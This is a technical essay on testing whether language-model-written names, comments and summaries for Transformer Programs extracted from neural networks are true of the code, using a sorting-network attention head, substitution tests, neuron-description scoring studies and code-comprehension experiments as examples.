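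Without the original names, any hint about the task has more influence on a language model's output. If the file is called `sort.py` or the prompt mentions sorting, the model may describe a sorting method from its training data instead of the position-based heuristics the network learned. For example, it might call a numerical head `count_smaller`, as if it came from the hand-written RASP sort, although no single head in a Transformer Program can count all the smaller tokens.

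There is some evidence that names in the input can distract a model. With a single attempt, Decaf passed more tests on machine code without names (59.1%) than on machine code with them (53.8%). Shypula and colleagues suspect that the model uses the function's name as a shortcut instead of working out what the code does.

Knowing the task creates a worse problem when the language model can rewrite code freely, because it could replace the whole sorting program with Python's built-in `sorted` function. One of Lee and colleagues' retrained networks sorts all 19,530 possible inputs correctly, so for that network the replacement would count as an exact simplification. It would be one readable line, but readers would learn nothing from it about how the network sorts. Testing outputs can't detect this substitution, but the syntax-tree check would reject it. It is therefore safer to simplify the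 code with known, mechanical rules and let the language model change only the names and comments.

Asjad's method can then help show where the names come from, even without originals. A researcher could ask the model for names from the intact program, then ask again after scrambling its variables. Extracted programs repeat the same few operations, so the researcher should also scramble the contents of the predicates and tables. In another run, the prompt could leave out the task or give a false one. If the model calls a head `count_smaller` whenever the prompt mentions sorting, regardless of the head's code, the name comes from the prompt.

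## Testing whether a name or summary is true of the code

An extracted program has no original names written by a programmer, so a name or comment added to it has to be checked against the code itself. For example, one attention head in the 300-line sorting program searches for a 1 or a 4, and Friedman and colleagues printed it with a comment of their own. According to their comment, the head looks for a 1 early in the sequence and for a 4 late in it.

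### A comment that fits six positions out of eight

The head's query is the position, and the token serves as both key and value. The predicate has a row for each of the eight positions:

| Position | Token the head searches for | Comment fits? | What the position can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | No | Start marker |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | Yes | A symbol, or (at 2) the end marker of a one-symbol input |
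| 3 to 6 | 4 | Yes | A symbol, or the end marker of a shorter input |
| 7 | 0 | No | End marker of a six-symbol input |

Positions 0 and 7 never hold a symbol (only six-symbol inputs use position 7), so the comment is correct wherever the program has a symbol to place. But this argument depends on the input format, which the head's code doesn't show. A reader who noticed the two unusual branches would have to look elsewhere to find out whether they matter.

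The words "early" and "late" are also unclear, because the head's rule doesn't depend on the length of the input. In a two-symbol input, the second symbol is the last one, but the head searches for a 1 there because the symbol is at position 2. The head searches for a 4 at a symbol's position only if the input has at least three symbols.

### What the comment leaves out

If the input contains the number, the head copies it. It doesn't matter which occurrence the head selects, since they are all the same token. If the number is missing, the head falls back on position 0 and copies the start marker. So the head in effect tests whether the number is present, and it is often missing. Of the 19,530 possible inputs, 5,460 (28%) contain no 1, and just as many contain no 4.

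The comment mentions only the search, although a failed search is often more informative than a successful one. If the input contains no 4, then 4 can't be the correct answer at any position. If it does contain a 4, the value of this information depends heavily on the position. These are the figures for six-symbol inputs:

| Output position | Number searched for | How often it is the correct answer, if present |
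|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 1 | 57% |
| 3 | 4 | 2% |
| 4 | 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4 | 47% |
| 6 | 4 | 100% |

At position 3, a 4 is correct only if at least four of the six symbols are 4s. Someone who took the comment to mean "looks for a 4 where 4s belong" would be right about position 6 but badly wrong about position 3.

The comment also omits how the program uses the result. When the head finds a number, that number's score goes up. When it doesn't, the classifier uses the start marker's row of weights, whether the head was looking for a 1 at position 1 or a 4 at position 6. If that row lowers the score of 4, it helps at position 6, where a missing 4 rules out the answer 4, but hurts at position 1 when the input is six 4s, because the correct answer there is 4.

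A complete comment would be something like "returns 1 at positions 1 and 2 if the input contains a 1, returns 4 at positions 3 to 6 if it contains a 4, and otherwise returns the start marker", plus the exceptions at positions 0 and 7. It would be about as long as the predicate, so an accurate comment saves little reading for a function this small. Its main use is to bring together facts from the predicate, the library function and the input format.

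### Comparing a name with its variable

A computer can check the comment if somebody rewrites it as a function:

```
def early_1_late_4(position, tokens):
    wanted = "1" if position <= 2 else "4"
    return wanted if wanted in tokens else START
```

To write the function, its author must decide where "early" ends and what happens when the search fails. A loop can then compare the function's output with `attn_0_0_outputs` at every position of all 19,530 inputs. The two would agree at every position that holds a symbol. At position 0, they would differ on 18,438 inputs, because they agree there only if the input contains neither a 1 nor a 3. At position 7, they would differ on 14,896 of the 15,625 six-symbol inputs. The comment's accuracy therefore depends on which positions count, so the claim should specify positions as well as inputs.

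The comment's accuracy also depends on what is counted. The predicate has 64 entries, one for each pair of position and token, and the comment gives the right value for 60 of them (94%). But a predicate that never matched anything would get 56 right (88%), because most entries are false. Counting rows gives six out of eight, which is a fairer description of the comment.

A name for coded values has to be translated into those codes before it can be compared with the program. In the double-histogram program, Friedman and colleagues explain the table's code 4 as a count of 1 and its code 0 as any higher count. To test the name `occurs_once`, one would translate "true" as 4 and "false" as 0. The name is then correct for every symbol, since a symbol always counts itself. It is also correct at the start marker, which occurs once, but only by coincidence. The head searches for padding there, so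 the count is 0, and the table returns 4 for that count too. The translation has to be fixed before the comparison, because someone who tried both translations of any two-valued variable would always find one that is right at least half the time.

This test checks one variable at a time. In the earlier counting program, a variable can pass the test under the name `occurrences` even though the matching summary of the whole program is false for an input of seven 4s.

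### Putting the name in the variable's place

A name may be wrong in a few cases while the function it describes still reproduces the program's answers. To test this, one can replace the variable with that function, run the program on the whole domain, and count the answers that change. Huang and colleagues' software does this automatically when it replaces a learned matrix with a primitive such as `k==q-1`.

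For the sorting head, the replacement changes values only at positions 0 and 7, but the change at position 0 could affect other positions because every categorical head reads position 0 when it finds no match. If a second-layer head copies `attn_0_0_outputs` and falls back on position 0, it can bring a 3 to a position that holds a symbol. With the comment's function, it would bring a 1 or a start marker instead. The odd branch at position 0 could therefore change the sorted output, and a reader can't rule this out from the first head's code.

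If no answers changed, a simplifier could replace the predicate's four branches with the comment's two-branch rule. The simplification would be exact on the domain, and the comment would be true of the new code but still false of the network, whose head searches for a 3 at position 0. An exact simplification preserves the answers but not necessarily the intermediate values, so anyone who reports that a name passed a test should say which version of the program they tested.

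Substitution also needs a control, because any name will pass if the answers don't depend on the variable. One control is to replace the variable with a constant, such as the start marker. Suppose the constant changes the answers to 3,000 inputs and the named function changes only 12. The function then causes 1 − 12/3,000 = 99.6% fewer changes than the constant. If the constant changes only 15 answers, the function's 12 changes are just 20% fewer. Match accuracy is 99.94% in both cases, so it doesn't show the difference.

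Names that pass separately should also be tested together, for the same reason as deletions.

### Predicting from the summary alone

Some summaries are too loose to rewrite as a function but might still help someone predict what the program will do. To test this, one can give a person or language model the summary and some inputs, but not the code, and score their predictions of the outputs. The baseline is the score of a second reader who knows only what task the program is for.

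For the sorting head, readers might predict the value of `attn_0_0_outputs` at each symbol position of a six-symbol input. A reader who knows only that the program sorts digits might guess that the head writes the correct answer, and would be right 31% of the time. A reader whose comment leaves out the fallback might always answer 1 at the first two positions and 4 at the other four, and would be right 74% of the time. A reader with the complete comment would be right 100% of the time.

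If the baseline reader scores c and the reader with the summary scores s, the summary supplies (s − c)/(1 − c) of the accuracy that the baseline reader lacks. By this measure, the original comment supplies about 62%. But the reader who scores 74% never looks at the symbols in the input and fails whenever the number is missing. If the number were missing from half the test inputs, the same reader would score 50%.

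The baseline matters even more for summaries of whole programs. The sorting program gets more than 99% of tokens right, so a reader who knows only the task can predict more than 99% of its output by sorting the input. Even a perfect summary could improve that prediction by less than one percentage point. The useful test inputs are the ones the program gets wrong. The frequency-ranking program gets 16.45% of whole answers right, and the summary "ranks values by frequency" adds nothing to the baseline because it just repeats the task.

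### Scoring descriptions of neurons

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recounts how OpenAI introduced a version of this prediction test in 2023 to score descriptions of neurons in language models. GPT-4 read five 64-token excerpts that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short description. It then predicted, from the description alone, how strongly each token in other texts would activate the neuron. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. OpenAI described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and about 1,000 of the descriptions scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI acknowledged that the descriptions capture correlations rather than mechanisms.

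The method is still in use. The scorer in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) predicts activations on a scale from 0 to 10, and *NeuronScope* (2026) measures the faithfulness of a description by the correlation between predicted and true activations. Correlation is a looser standard than equality. If the true activations are 0, 0, 0 and 10 and the predictions are 0, 0, 0 and 5, the correlation is 1. Halving a variable in an extracted program would usually matter, because later lines use its exact value.

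A description can also get a high simulation score while missing the neuron's causal role in the model's output, according to a 2023 finding cited in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026). The substitution test is meant to catch this kind of error. Chen also cites a 2026 finding that standard scoring methods give good scores even for features taken from transformers with random weights.

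Chen's own experiments show that some test sets allow high scores without any description. The experiments concern features from sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many parts, each active on relatively few tokens. In a common test called fuzzing, a language model reads a description and a text with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Neuronpedia, a public database of such features, stores examples as 17-token excerpts cut around the point of strongest activation, so the peak is exactly in the middle in 91.3% of the positive examples.

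Chen tested the rule "answer yes if the ninth token is marked" on 500 random features. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative examples, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the scoring code, and the exact version of that code is uncertain. But a rule based only on the number of marks, which is less sensitive to this problem, scored 0.969.

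OpenAI's simulation data has a different weakness. Its files list the texts with the strongest activations first. A rule that predicts activity throughout the first five texts and none elsewhere reached an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, so its score is somewhat inflated. The rule works because the correlation pools all tokens, so a predictor can score well by identifying which texts activate the neuron, without identifying which words in them do.

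The score of 0.838 is hard to interpret because a rule that ignores the description scores 0.979. These results don't prove that the language models relied on such cues, however. In the few fuzzing examples where the middle-token rule was wrong, the language models rarely gave the same wrong answer, and a planned test didn't show that the position cue changed the ranking of features.

On ordinary text cut at random points, the middle position no longer helps. With the correct descriptions, Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, reached a correlation of 0.331 on this text. The correlation fell to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among features, and the best rule based only on position scored 0.015. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence for a description only if it beats every such rule on the same examples and shuffling the descriptions removes the advantage.

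The same standard would suit extracted programs. For the sorting head, the fixed answers of 1 at early positions and 4 at late ones correspond to Chen's position rule, and the summary of a different head can serve as the shuffled description. Extracted programs have an important advantage over neurons because the comparison can cover every input in a small domain, so the result doesn't depend on how someone chose the examples.

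### Correct answers for the wrong reasons

A language model can also give a correct description that it didn't get from the network. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of several networks and asked what each had learned. Kundu wrote the grading rules for each experiment before the first request, repeated most questions three to five times per network, and included ten untrained networks as controls. Claude recognized all ten as untrained.

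In one experiment, three small transformers had learned to predict characters in Python code, romanized Japanese and English. Kundu removed the parts that link the networks to particular characters. Claude then answered "English" in all 15 runs, which was correct for only one of the three networks. Had Kundu tested only that network, the answer would have looked completely reliable. In the same runs, though, Claude always included the network's main copying head among the heads it identified, and Kundu confirmed this by running the networks. A single description can therefore combine a finding from the weights with a guess, and testing one part gives little evidence about the other.

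Another test accidentally suggested a wrong answer. Kundu wanted networks for four control tasks to look alike, so he padded them all to eight inputs and four actions. The network for LunarLander, a standard landing game, has the same shape, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. On the network for a different task, Claude noted pairs of nearly equal outputs that didn't fit this answer, but explained them as the lander's paired side engines.

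Grading free text was also unreliable. All seven descriptions of a network that draws circles mentioned handwritten digits instead, but two were marked correct because they contained the word "ring". An automatic judge of Claude's drawings had to choose between a circle, a square and a triangle, and it marked all 15 drawings in the main test as correct, including some of digits. Graders of code summaries should therefore allow the verdict "none of these" and score the main claim rather than isolated words.

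The result most relevant to named heads comes from three pairs of language models, in which one model had learned to repeat the user's suggested answer and the other to answer correctly. Claude correctly identified which model repeated suggestions in all six runs using weights alone, and in all six using attention patterns as well. In each run it also named the head where it thought the models differed. Kundu counted a head as verified if, on 200 new prompts, its attention to the suggestion was at least 0.10 higher in the repeating model than in the other, and at least twice as high. All six heads Claude named with access to attention patterns met this standard, but none of the six it named from weights alone did.

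The six claims that failed may still be true. Claude had inferred from the weights that those heads copy answer labels, which concerns what a head writes, but the test measured where it reads. Kundu points this out and notes that he didn't test the copying claims by disabling the heads. In an extracted program, the select line shows where a head reads and the aggregate line shows what it writes. Checking a name like `finds_suggestion` therefore means checking the predicate, while checking `copies_answer` also means checking the value.

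### What misleading names do to readers

How dangerous a false name is depends on whether people also read the code it describes. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 computer science students to predict the output of short Python and JavaScript functions. Each student answered 12 questions without running any code. Every function had five versions, and each student saw only one of them.

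| Version of the code | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Original variable names | 40.46 |
| Meaningless names | 38.68 |
| Misleading names | 38.02 |
| Altered control flow | 34.15 |
| Altered control flow and meaningless names | 31.09 |

Students answered correctly 2.44 percentage points less often with misleading names than with the original ones. With about 120 answers per version, that is a difference of roughly three answers, and misleading and meaningless names differed by less than one answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that misleading names are worse than meaningless ones. Students also took about a minute longer on all the altered versions than on the original code, which took them 140 seconds on average. This suggests that many of them didn't simply trust the names.

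But the experiment probably underestimates the risk for extracted programs. The students had to trace the code to answer, while someone reading a summary may never look at the code. The misleading names were also mostly random. One function that adds up the three previous terms of a sequence was named `smoothArea`, which hardly suggests a specific wrong output. A name like `previous_token`, for a head that fits that description with one exception, is more convincing because it's almost right.

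Ordinary names can mislead unintentionally. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes an experiment by Avidan and Feitelson in which programmers read functions with either the developers' variable names or the letters a, b, c and so on. Some of the developers' names were worse than the letters, even though the developers knew what their code was for. Nobody knows what most heads in an extracted program are for.

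Language models are also sensitive to names. *When Names Disappear* (2025) describes a test of this in which models predict the output of programs whose names are neutral, confusing, borrowed from another field or false, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. According to *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), earlier work on smaller code models found that misleading names hurt performance more than random strings did. The same paper reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when reconstructing obfuscated code.

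This last result matters for any tool that adds names first and summaries later. If the model wrongly names a variable `previous_token`, it may repeat the mistake in the summary, which will then seem to confirm the name. Writing the summary from the unnamed code avoids this, and if the name and summary disagree, a reader knows to check that part of the code.

These experiments used deliberately altered code, so they don't show how often such errors happen in practice. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own results and doesn't claim a basic difference between human and model readers. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) notes that predicting outputs is an imperfect measure of understanding.

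### Does annotation bring back unverified interpretation?

One could object that names and summaries bring back the guesswork that Transformer Programs were meant to remove. Readers who rely on them and skip the code are again trusting an interpretation that nobody derived from the weights, and they may find it more persuasive than before because it appears beside exact code.

Readers can check an annotation against the code, which is an advantage over neuron descriptions, since those have no readable program beneath them. Anyone who doubts the comment on the sorting head can find both exceptions within a few lines. The advantage is smaller for a 2,145-line program for ranking by frequency, because few people will read the code. It is smaller still when the relevant fact is somewhere else, such as in the input format or the file of classifier weights.

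A name that specifies a value for every input, such as `early_1_late_4`, can be tested by running the code and comparing values. `PREPOSITION`, as a label for V03, can't be tested this way until somebody supplies a list of prepositions and decides how many exceptions to allow. Comparing values can't confirm a claim about purpose, such as the reason given in "Looks for a 4 because large numbers belong at the end."

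A summary can predict a network's outputs correctly and still describe the wrong method. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) considers the task of deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. A program can sort the list and check the result, or it can look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva wrote four sorting versions and two counting versions in RASP and turned them into transformers. All six versions solve the task, so correct output predictions can't show which one a network uses, but its intermediate values can help. Sun and Toneva scored how interchangeable the internal representations of two groups of networks were. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

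In an extracted program, intermediate values have their own lines of code, so a reader can test a summary like "sorts, then checks" by looking for a variable that holds the sorted list. However, Sun and Toneva note that researchers have no precise definition of a valid interpretation, and cite a 2025 result that one circuit can fit several algorithms, and one algorithm can fit several circuits. Two people may reasonably summarize the program differently even when every variable name has passed its tests.

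An untested name can mislead readers in a way that a placeholder doesn't. Someone who reads `attn_0_3_outputs` knows that they still have to find out what it holds, but an untested `previous_token` gives them no reason to check the last position. Readers don't understand unnamed code either, though. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues supports this, since students got about 60% of the answers wrong even with the original variable names, on functions of fewer than 15 lines. Altering the control flow hurt them more than changing the names did, which is a reason to simplify an extracted program before naming anything in it.

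The objection therefore holds for untested names and summaries and for claims about purpose, but not for names that have passed a comparison on a stated domain. A tool can show which names have been tested by keeping the original name until a new one passes and recording the result beside it, for example "matches at positions 1 to 6 on all 19,530 inputs; differs at 0 and 7". It should repeat the comparison after every simplification, because a change that preserves all the program's answers can still make a tested name false.
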